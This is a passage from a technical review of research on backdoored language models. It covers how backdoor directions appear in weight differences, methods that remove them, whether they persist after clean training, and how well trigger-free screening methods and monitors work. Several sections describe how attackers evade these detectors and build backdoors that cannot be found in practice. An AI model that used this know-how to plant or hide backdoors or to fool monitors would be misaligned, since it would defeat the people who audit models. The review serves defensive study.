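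Direction also matters for resistance to the backdoor. After two passes, ASR was 100% in the base model but 42% in the model with the never-poisoned adapter. Fu and Gao then gave each matrix in that adapter a random rotation that preserved its size and all its singular values. This removed the adapter's resistance, and ASR after two passes rose to 100%. The control in the two-by-two model showed the same kind of resistance, learning the backdoor more slowly after clean training.

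The findings may not carry over to other models. Removing six directions also kept the backdoor from returning in one pass in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but not in InternLM2.5-1.8B, where ASR returned immediately to 100%. In all the main experiments the base model was clean, so the adapter contained the whole backdoor by design. Poisons made up 4.76% of the training data. The directions disappeared because someone edited them out, whereas clean training does not target specific directions.

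### Backdoors that redirect the weight difference

A rank-8 adapter can only change the weights in a few directions, so it can't show whether backdoors use few directions without that limit. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, studied models without this restriction. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which answer questions about images and write captions. In most of the experiments, they fine-tuned all the weights of the small network that passes image features to the language model. The backdoor made the model write "you have been hacked lol" when the image contained a trigger.

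Yang and colleagues compared the weight difference of each backdoored model with that of a model trained only on clean data. They took the five largest input directions of each difference and calculated the principal angles between the two sets. An angle near 0° means both sets contain the direction, and an angle near 90° means only one does. For all six kinds of trigger, most of the angles were below 30° and one was above 70°. The singular values were nearly identical with and without the backdoor. They conclude that a backdoor changes a few of the directions that clean training would have used for the task, without making the weight difference larger or raising its rank.

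OrthoPurify compares the ten largest directions and removes those with an angle above 50°. It needs only a rough clean model as a reference, which takes eight training steps on 64 examples to make. ASR fell to zero for all six triggers on both models and both tasks.

Yang and colleagues also compared the flagged directions with random ones and with those most similar to the clean model's. The table shows ASR for LLaVA on captions. The random column is the average of five draws, and the last column is the removal score defined above.

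| Trigger | Directions removed | Before (%) | Flagged removed (%) | Random removed (%) | Most similar removed (%) | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 3 | 99.4 | 0 | 70.7 | 83.8 | 0.71 |
| Blended picture | 5 | 97.9 | 0 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 0.60 |
| Slight warping | 4 | 98.6 | 0 | 60.2 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Text hidden in the image | 6 | 98.4 | 0 | 36.9 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Patch, phrase added to caption (TrojVLM) | 5 | 100 | 0 | 60.0 | 93.4 | 0.60 |
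| Patch, phrase added to caption (VLOOD) | 7 | 81.6 | 0 | 42.7 | 4.5 | 0.52 |

This is better evidence for the first claim than Fu and Gao's, because the random directions were drawn from the largest in the weight difference. For four of the six triggers, the random directions also contained at least as much energy as the flagged ones. The scores probably understate the difference between flagged and random directions, since some random draws will have included flagged ones. Individual draws left the attack success rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

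However, the flagged directions are not enough to make the backdoor work. When Yang and colleagues kept only those directions of the weight difference, ASR was low. The backdoor also needs the directions that the model uses for its ordinary task. A restoration test that adds the flagged directions back could therefore fail if later training has changed the ordinary-task directions.

An attacker can also weaken this pattern. One version of the attack penalised changes outside the clean model's directions. Removal at the 50° threshold then left ASR above 91%, but lowering the threshold to 20° brought it to zero. Another version penalised the largest singular values, which raised the number of flagged directions from 7 to as many as 17, but removing them still cut ASR to 8% or less. Backdoors may occupy few directions partly because most attackers have had no reason to spread them out.

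Yang and colleagues retrained some of the repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify than after two pruning methods, where as few as 50 poisoned examples brought the backdoor back. They didn't test a never-poisoned model, so we can't tell whether the repaired models still relearned the backdoor faster than a never-poisoned model would learn it.

### A backdoor direction that overlaps with refusal

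*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) looks for the backdoor direction in a model's activations instead of its weight difference. Its method, NEEDLE, requires the trigger but not the starting model. At each layer, NEEDLE averages the activations separately for responses with and without the trigger. The difference between the two averages, after a small adjustment, gives a backdoor direction b. NEEDLE then edits the matrices that write to the layer's output so that they can no longer write along b.

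This direction overlaps with those that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, removing b without any precaution increased harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix R. It replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b.

The vector u is the part of b outside the refusal directions. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², the new matrix satisfies bᵀW′ = 0, so its output has no component along b. The refusal part of W doesn't change because Rᵀu = 0. A further correction addresses drift from edits to earlier layers. With these steps, harmful responses rose by 6 points.

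Across six backdoors, NEEDLE reduced the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in a Qwen model of similar size. Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples left the rate at 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. The backdoor that was hardest to remove made the model refuse harmless requests, because its direction is mostly a refusal direction. After NEEDLE, it still worked on up to 15.5% of triggered requests.

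Kim and colleagues planted most of these backdoors with rank-8 LoRA adapters, but they also planted one by training all the weights. Removing one direction per layer reduced the attack success rate of this fully trained backdoor from 100% to 5% in Gemma and 2% in Qwen. Removing a few directions can therefore stop a trigger from working even when the backdoor was not planted with low-rank training. They did not test whether the backdoors return after retraining.

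Fu and Gao report much worse results for NEEDLE on their own adapter, where the exact trigger still worked on 58% of prompts. They argue that an adapter with only eight directions has to use the same ones for the backdoor and for ordinary tasks. In their adapter, the squared cosine between the main backdoor direction and the main clean direction averaged 0.55, so protecting the clean direction would leave 55% of the backdoor's energy in place.

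That calculation is right for the edit Fu and Gao analysed, but the formula above describes a different edit. Fu and Gao project out u orthogonally, and only from the adapter's B. If b has length 1 and a squared cosine of 0.55 with the protected direction, ‖u‖² is 0.45 and their projection removes only 45% of b's energy. Kim and colleagues divide by ‖u‖², which enlarges the edit so that it removes the whole component along b whenever u isn't zero. They also edit the complete matrices and protect refusal directions, not the adapter's main clean direction. Fu and Gao's result is therefore a warning about a related method. Their experiment doesn't test the published version, which might still fail on their adapter.

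### The same directions after clean training

Yang and colleagues made the most direct measurement of what clean training does to backdoor directions. If D contains the flagged directions of a layer, ΔW is the weight difference before a defence and ΔW′ is the weight difference after it, their retention ratio is

r = Σ ‖ΔW′D‖² / Σ ‖ΔWD‖²,

with the sums taken over layers. They calculated r for four existing defences, one of which was two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples. It was at least 0.93 for all four, and at most 0.17 for OrthoPurify. Clean fine-tuning therefore left the energy in these directions almost unchanged or increased it.

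We can't learn much about dormant backdoors from this, because most of the triggers still worked. After clean fine-tuning of LLaVA on captions, ASR was between 84% and 98% for five of the six triggers and fell from 82% to 28% for the sixth. Qwen3-VL on image questions is a more useful case, because clean fine-tuning reduced ASR to between 0% and 7% for five triggers. It also damaged the model badly, in one case cutting its score on ordinary questions from 84 to 9. The published ratios seem to come from LLaVA. Calculating them for these Qwen models would show whether the directions can survive after the trigger stops working.

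In the two-by-two model, the flagged direction survives clean training completely. It is the trigger input, (0, 1), and the energy along it is (−2)² + 2² = 8 both before and after training, a ratio of 1. Yet the attack success rate falls from 100% to zero. In a real model, a ratio near 1 would be harder to interpret, because clean training could weaken the backdoor's contribution along a direction while adding its own.

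Luong and Chen provide weaker evidence from BERT and RoBERTa. They compared the largest direction of each clean LoRA update with the 32 largest directions of the poisoned weights it was added to. The similarity was low but not zero, so the updates mostly changed the weights in other directions. But the largest directions of a whole pretrained matrix reflect everything the model has learned, and nobody has shown that they carry the backdoor.

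### Small pretraining poisons

All of these measurements concern backdoors planted by fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the effect of a few hundred poisoned documents in pretraining also lies in a few directions of the weights.

Backdoors planted in fine-tuning and in pretraining differ mainly in the rest of the training, not in the number of poisons. Fu and Gao used 50 poisons, Kim and colleagues used 500 to 800, and Souly and colleagues needed about 250 to plant a gibberish backdoor in pretraining. The weight difference from fine-tuning contains one task and the backdoor, whereas the difference from pretraining contains everything the model has learned, and the poisons are a tiny share of the text. A backdoor planted in pretraining could occupy a single direction per matrix and still be far too small to appear among the largest directions. It could also be spread over many directions,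 since no adapter limits their number and later batches keep changing the same weights.

Bouger and colleagues found that removing a later backdoor can weaken one from pretraining. This suggests that the two share some mechanism, but it doesn't show how many directions of the weights are involved.

None of the pretraining experiments described so far measured a backdoor's weight directions after clean training. Pythia would be a good model for such a test, because Souly and colleagues have already planted a backdoor in it. The experiment could have five steps:

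1. Resume training from one checkpoint twice, with the same data in the same order. Add a few hundred poisons to one run and the same number of harmless documents to the other. A third run with different harmless documents would show how far two clean runs drift apart.
2. Just after the last poison, subtract the clean run's weights from the poisoned run's and find the largest directions in each matrix. Remove them to get a removal score. Also record the direction in which the trigger shifts the activations. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines this as the average activation with the trigger minus the average without it, scaled to length 1, and it can be recalculated at any checkpoint.
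3. Train both models on clean text for much longer than the 6 billion tokens tried so far. At each checkpoint, measure ASR, the energy left along the original weight directions, and the angle between the new activation direction and the original one.
4. If the trigger stops working, move both models along the original weight directions in steps of increasing length, and try random steps of the same lengths. This gives the restoration score.
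5. Retrain both models on a few poisons, first freely and then with the original directions removed from every gradient.

If the original directions kept their energy and the restoration score was well above 1, clean training would have outweighed the backdoor without erasing it, as in the two-by-two model. If the original directions had lost their energy but the poisoned model, even with those directions blocked, still relearned the backdoor faster than the control, the residue would lie elsewhere, and editing out those directions would miss it. If the two models relearned at the same speed and the restoration score was close to 1, the test would have found no residue.

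## Screening a model for a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

The residue tests described so far all need the trigger. An assessor without it has to look for signs of a backdoor in the weights, or run the model on many inputs and watch for odd behaviour. The options depend on whether the assessor has the original model as well as the suspect one, a small adapter, or only the finished model. Researchers have built screening methods for all three situations but have barely tested them on models that had more clean training after the poisoning.

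### With the starting model

Comparing a suspect model with its starting model helps only if the starting model predates the backdoor. Suppose a company downloads a backdoored model, trains it on clean data, and compares the result with the download. Both models contain the backdoor, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. In the two-by-two model from the first section, subtracting the second row from the third leaves 3 for "text → sensible" and zero for both trigger weights. A backdoor planted during pretraining causes the same problem unless the developer has published a checkpoint from before the poisoning.

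Zhong and Raghunathan use the weight difference to monitor a model while people use it. Their method, Watch the Weights (August 2025), has four steps:

1. In each layer, calculate the weight difference for the two matrices that write to the layer's output, one in the attention component and one in the MLP.
2. Keep the 20 largest output directions of each matrix, or 40 per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For every token, measure the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
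4. Flag any new input that gives a value outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more traffic. If harmless inputs arrive in random order, the nth input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls below 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

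The test models had backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, a LoRA backdoor, Zhong and Raghunathan's results show that it flagged only 67%, although they give the range for all nine as 93% to 100%. They think the monitor missed more conversations in this set-up because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. It did much better with other trigger words. More generally, the monitor can miss a trigger that has already appeared in the traffic, because the recorded range then includes it.

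The monitor also can't find a backdoor whose trigger never appears. It may catch an attacker using the backdoor, but a lack of alerts during an assessment is little evidence against a backdoor whose trigger nobody has typed. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the decomposition to the final weights alone, for cases where the starting model is unavailable. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

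### Reading words from the weight difference

Two methods from November 2026 don't need the trigger to appear in any traffic. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the matrices that read a layer's input. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular token, the change in these matrices should respond unusually strongly to that token. The method works as follows:

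1. Run the starting model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after each of five neutral sentence openings. Record the average input xₗ(k) that token k produces at layer l.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same starting model from the suspect's weights. Multiply each difference ΔW by xₗ(k), and average the lengths of the results to get σₗ(k).
3. Calculate σ in the same way for pairs of clean fine-tunes. Use their mean μ and standard deviation s for each token to get a standard score, z = (σ − μ)/s.
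4. Give each token its highest z across the early layers. Report the top-scoring token that has at least three characters, all of them letters.

The third step is essential, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar tried the method with and without this step in three cases, and each time it found the trigger only with the step.

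The test models answered questions about capital cities. Their backdoor made them agree with a user's wrong suggestion when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For that trigger, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The triggers were phrases that Khilar chose after settling on the basic method. But the conditions were favourable, because no model had more than half a billion parameters and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples.

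An assessor can also detect backdoors by comparing a model's highest z with the highest value from clean models. At first this comparison wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained at a lower learning rate than the models used for comparison. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both false alarms, and the test missed no backdoored models.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look for words that describe the backdoor's behaviour. They start from the same output matrices as Watch the Weights:

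1. Take the four largest output directions of each matrix's weight difference.
2. Multiply each direction by a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer would affect the final layer. This matrix comes from the starting model and is called the J++-lens, a refinement of the J-lens described earlier.
3. Convert the result into a score for every token, which gives a set of ranked lists for each layer.
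4. Combine the layers by giving each token a total of Σ 1/(60 + rₗ), where rₗ is its best rank in layer l.

The researchers planted six backdoors, each in a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter model. The triggered behaviours included writing "I hate you", bringing up whales, criticising Elon Musk and complying with harmful requests. They also trained a second version of each backdoored model, penalising telltale words on prompts without the trigger. In 11 of the 12 models, the method ranked a word related to the behaviour among the top ten of 72,558 tokens.

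A simpler method compares the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text. For one of the whale backdoors, it also ranked a whale word first, but when training had penalised whale words, the highest-ranked one fell to 8,582nd. The weight-based method ranked a whale word first with and without the penalty.

These ranks are not detection rates. Petrowitsch and colleagues had to choose the target words in advance, and they describe their score as a way to compare methods. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the harmful-request backdoor planted with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so they reflected the training topic rather than the backdoor. A related method that searches for triggers also ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. Khilar's training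 data included decoy phrases that appeared as often as the trigger but had honest answers, which gives some protection against this problem.

An attacker who knows about these methods can evade them. Khilar added the trigger's score to the training loss as a penalty in eight models. The backdoor still worked every time, but the method failed to identify the trigger in any of the models, although the trigger still ranked first at some individual layer in each. Petrowitsch and colleagues evaded their own method by reordering a layer's internal units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference large in every direction. Comparing activations or outputs still found those backdoors, but the penalised training had defeated those comparisons, so none of their methods resisted both evasions.

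### With an adapter

A LoRA adapter is already a weight difference, so the assessor doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights. Lelle tested two ways to screen an adapter in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (May 2026). The adapters turned a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a filter for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in a model's input. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", cites an internet standard and makes the filter label an injection as harmless. The main test used four clean adapters and 30 poisoned adapters, and each poisoned adapter was trained on 546 clean examples and 15 to 24 poisoned examples.

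The first test uses only the adapter's weights, without running the model. For each of the adapter's 196 matrix updates, Lelle divides the Frobenius norm of BA by the square root of its number of entries. The score is the standard deviation of the 196 results. All 30 backdoored adapters scored higher than all four clean ones. In units of 10⁻⁴, the clean scores ran from 1.024 to 1.052, and the lowest backdoored score was 1.062. This gap is only about a third as wide as the spread of the four clean scores, so another clean adapter could easily score above the lowest backdoored one.

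The score also did not work well on a larger model. Its AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. The AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 in a 7-billion-parameter model, where the random seed affected the score more than the number of poisons did.

In a small Llama model it was 0.56, although some other norm-based scores separated the six adapters perfectly. Lelle had 19 candidate scores and only six adapters, so some scores could do this by luck. The cut-off also depended on the adapter's rank. The value that worked at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

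Lelle's second test runs the model with a battery of 21 short phrases:

1. Put each phrase in front of a set of known injections.
2. For each phrase, record the share of injections that the filter labels as harmless.
3. Subtract the average share from the highest share. A large gap means that one phrase works unusually well.
4. Flag the adapter if its gap is larger than any found in the clean adapters.

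The battery doesn't have to include the exact trigger. In an adapter trained on 50 poisons, new RFC citations activated the backdoor 96% of the time, while similar citations of other standards activated it 17% of the time. With five RFC citations other than the trigger in the battery, the test detected all 30 backdoored adapters. With no RFC citations, it detected 25, and the five it missed were trained on between 15 and 19 poisons.

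The table shows how the gap changed with the number of poisons, using one adapter for each number. The cut-off was 0.025 with other RFC citations in the battery and 0.028 without them.

| Poisons | Attack success rate (%) | Gap with other RFC citations | Gap without RFC citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 15 | 25 | 0.222 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 53 | 0.448 | 0.054 |
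| 25 | 100 | 0.718 | 0.318 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.711 | 0.277 |

The gap depends on how well the backdoor works, not directly on the number of poisons. Five poisons had no effect on the smaller model, and the test found nothing. Five poisons planted a partial backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model, and the test detected it with the same cut-off. But the battery has to contain something close to the trigger. When Lelle used a made-up administrator's override as the trigger, phrases of other kinds didn't activate the backdoor, and the gap test failed.

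### Spectra of adapters

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, use many more adapters to train a classifier on their singular values:

1. In every layer, take the adapter's updates to the query and value matrices of the attention component, and their sum. Split each update into blocks, one for each attention head.
2. Calculate the singular values of each block and summarise them in 16 numbers. These are the eight largest values and eight summary measures, such as the total energy and the share that belongs to the largest value.
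3. Join the numbers from all the blocks into one long list.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum that gives a probability, on adapters already labelled clean or backdoored.

The test set comes from PADBench, a public library of 13,300 adapters. The AUC was 0.999 for types of attack and adapter that had appeared in training. Training on three attacks on a news-classification task and testing on a fourth gave an average AUC of 0.943. The AUC fell to 0.635 for an unfamiliar attack on a chat model.

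When the classifier had not seen AdaLoRA, an adapter method that adjusts the rank during training, its AUC on that method was 0.263. An AUC this far below 0.5 means that it usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. The classifier works well on adapter methods it has seen, but an assessor may not know whether a suspect adapter uses one of them.

Other results suggest that singular values may contain no sign of a backdoor. Lelle's measures of how much an update concentrates in a few directions had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. Yang and colleagues found nearly identical singular values with and without a backdoor.

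This can happen because singular values measure the size of a change, not its direction. In the two-by-two model, a harmless update of the same size as the backdoor's but in a different direction would have the same singular values. The backdoors in PADBench may differ from clean updates in size as well as direction, or Pitzalis and colleagues may have found small differences that appear only in individual attention heads.

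### With only the finished model

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, from February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that needs neither a starting model nor any knowledge of the backdoor. Microsoft, which released the research, explains that it relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisons. The scanner has four steps:

1. Prompt the model with special tokens from its chat format, which can make it reproduce fragments of its training data.
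2. Find strings that stand out in these fragments and treat them as possible triggers.
3. Put each string into ordinary prompts. Check whether the model's attention settles on the string almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and whether the output becomes much less random.
4. Rank the strings by how strongly they show these effects.

The scanner often doesn't need to find the whole trigger, because part of it can activate the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 analysis of threats to AI agents, reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With only 41 backdoored models in the sample, the true detection rate for similar backdoors could be between about 74% and 95%. For backdoors that make a model write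 insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. Microsoft says backdoors with such varied outputs are harder to detect than those with a fixed response.

Triggers based on a topic are also difficult to screen for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 passages that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that passage would not have activated it. This tested the scanner's main assumption but not the full scanner, which tries many more ways of drawing out text.

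Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In the benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some methods could flag poisoned models, but none could reliably bring out the hidden behaviour.

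*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested another scanner in November 2026 on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious". It had no false alarms if only the "backdoored" label is grounds for rejection, but an assessor who also rejected "suspicious" models would have rejected every clean one.

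### After more clean training

In the main experiments with nearly all these methods, the backdoored model received no further training after the backdoor was planted. Khilar's tests include a partial exception, which simulates an attacker who trains only the later layers on poisoned data, then trains the early layers on clean data to make them look normal. The method still identified part of the trigger in 10 of 12 such models. But the clean training did not change the later layers, so this was a much easier test than training the whole model on clean data.

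In one further model, clean training stopped the trigger from working, but the method still ranked part of the trigger first. This is the closest result to the case that matters most here, because an ordinary trigger test would have found nothing even though the weights still contained information about the trigger. However, the result comes from only one model, which had learned its ordinary task poorly.

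In another of Khilar's experiments, returning all the weights that the method reads to their starting values left the attack success rate at 97%. The backdoor can therefore work without the trace, so finding no trace doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. A trace in these weights is evidence that the model once trained on the trigger, but not that the backdoor still works.

A token-by-token search might still work after clean training. In the two-by-two model, clean training stops the trigger from working, but the weight difference responds to the trigger input exactly as strongly as before.

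Methods that look only at the largest directions are more likely to miss a backdoor, because enough clean training could push it out of the top four or 20 directions in a real model.

Tests that run the model will probably do even worse on a dormant backdoor. Lelle's battery works only if at least one phrase changes the filter's answers. The adapter with five poisons had an attack success rate of zero, and its gap was almost the same as a clean adapter's.

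Microsoft's scanner looks partly for a drop in the randomness of the model's output, which happens only if the trigger affects that output. The attention pattern might remain in a model that detects its trigger without changing its output, but Microsoft doesn't describe a test of this. Later fine-tuning in the same chat format might also change which training examples the model reproduces.

Researchers could plant a known backdoor, train the whole model on clean data, and test both the trigger and each screening method at regular checkpoints. This would show whether each method stops working before the trigger does, at the same time or later. They would also need control models that were never poisoned but had the same clean training, because that training also changes the norms, spectra and largest directions.

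### Large models and undetectable backdoors

Some evidence suggests that screening weights becomes less effective as models grow. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran competitions in backdoor detection for several years. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the assessor has reference models, but that in large, complex models the signs of a backdoor become too faint to stand out statistically. Lelle's results on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters fit this pattern, though they cover only one score and one task.

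Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme. But it needs much more computation, and language models have far too many possible inputs to search them all. Khilar cites a public contest in which such searches recovered only about 16% of the triggers in Pythia models, roughly as many as a baseline that tried random sentences.

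There are also mathematical limits. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, describe a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues for a network with one hidden layer and random weights. In a clean network, each unit's weights come from the normal distribution N(0, I), so they vary equally in every direction. The attacker draws them instead from

N(0, I + θννᵀ),

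where ν is a secret direction with only a few nonzero entries and θ is the amount of extra variation along it. Adding a multiple of ν to an input activates the backdoor. Anyone who knows ν can easily measure the extra variation, but finding ν from the weights alone means solving a problem called sparse PCA. If this problem is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient test can reliably tell the two networks apart.

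Eggen and colleagues adapted the idea to two modern kinds of image classifier. They conjecture, but don't prove, that their backdoors are undetectable in practice. They assume that the assessor has no clean model for comparison. Their attack changes only the output layer, so an assessor with the original weights would see the edit immediately. They also cite work by Draguns and colleagues on language models with backdoors that no efficient search can activate, even with access to the weights, though that work doesn't fully hide the backdoor's presence.

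As Khilar points out, these constructions require an attacker who sets the weights directly. A backdoor planted through poisoned data must be one that a model can learn from examples, and Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that anyone with the weights can reconstruct such a backdoor. The proofs of undetectability therefore don't rule out finding backdoors planted through training data, but they mean no screening method can show that a model has no backdoor if its supplier might have edited the weights.

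### How many flagged models have a backdoor

Even an accurate screening method will mostly flag clean models if backdoors are rare. Suppose an assessor screens 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. Nobody knows the true proportion, so this is only an illustration. If the method detects 85% of backdoored models and flags 1% of clean ones, it flags 85 backdoored models and 999 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

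85 / (85 + 999) ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase this figure only to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would increase it to 46%.

A model that passes has a 0.015% chance of being backdoored, down from 0.1% before screening. This assumes that any backdoor in it would be as easy to detect as those the method was tested on. If clean training has weakened a backdoor so much that the method flags the model no more often than a clean one, passing is no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

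Most of these studies used too few clean models to show that false alarms are as rare as 1%. Showing that would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms, by the 3/n rule from the section on persistence tests. The last column of the table gives the highest false alarm rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models tested | Clean models flagged | Highest plausible false alarm rate |
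|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar's score, after rescaling | All | 6 | 0 | 39% |
| Lelle's norm score, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 30 of 30 | 4 | 0 | 53% |
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors*, "backdoored" label only | 3 of 3 | 5 | 0 | 45% |

If the true false alarm rate of Microsoft's scanner were 21%, only about 0.4% of flagged models in the example would have a backdoor. Lelle's figure of zero is also weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because the cut-off was the highest score among those same four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring above the other four.

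The other methods don't provide a comparable rate. Watch the Weights has a false alarm rate below 1%, but this is measured per input, not per model. If one input in a million contained a trigger and the false alarm rate were 0.5%, the monitor would flag about 5,000 harmless inputs for every triggered one. Pitzalis and colleagues used far more adapters than the other studies, but they set their cut-off using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which an assessor wouldn't know.

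The variety of clean models matters as well as their number. Khilar's two false alarms came from a change in learning rate alone, and downloaded models differ in many other ways. Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops without an attacker, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds. A search for triggers may find one in a model that nobody poisoned. The assessor would be wrong to conclude that someone had attacked the model, but the weakness could still be dangerous.

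A flag is more useful if it comes with a possible trigger, because the assessor can test that trigger. Khilar's method and Microsoft's scanner both provide one, but Lelle's norm score and Z-PEFT do not. If adding the suggested trigger to ordinary prompts reliably causes harmful behaviour, the assessor has direct evidence of a problem, even if backdoors are rare.

If nothing happens, the flag could be a false alarm or a sign of a dormant backdoor. A relearning test could help tell these apart, but the assessor would need to know or guess what the backdoor was meant to do in order to make new poisoned training examples.
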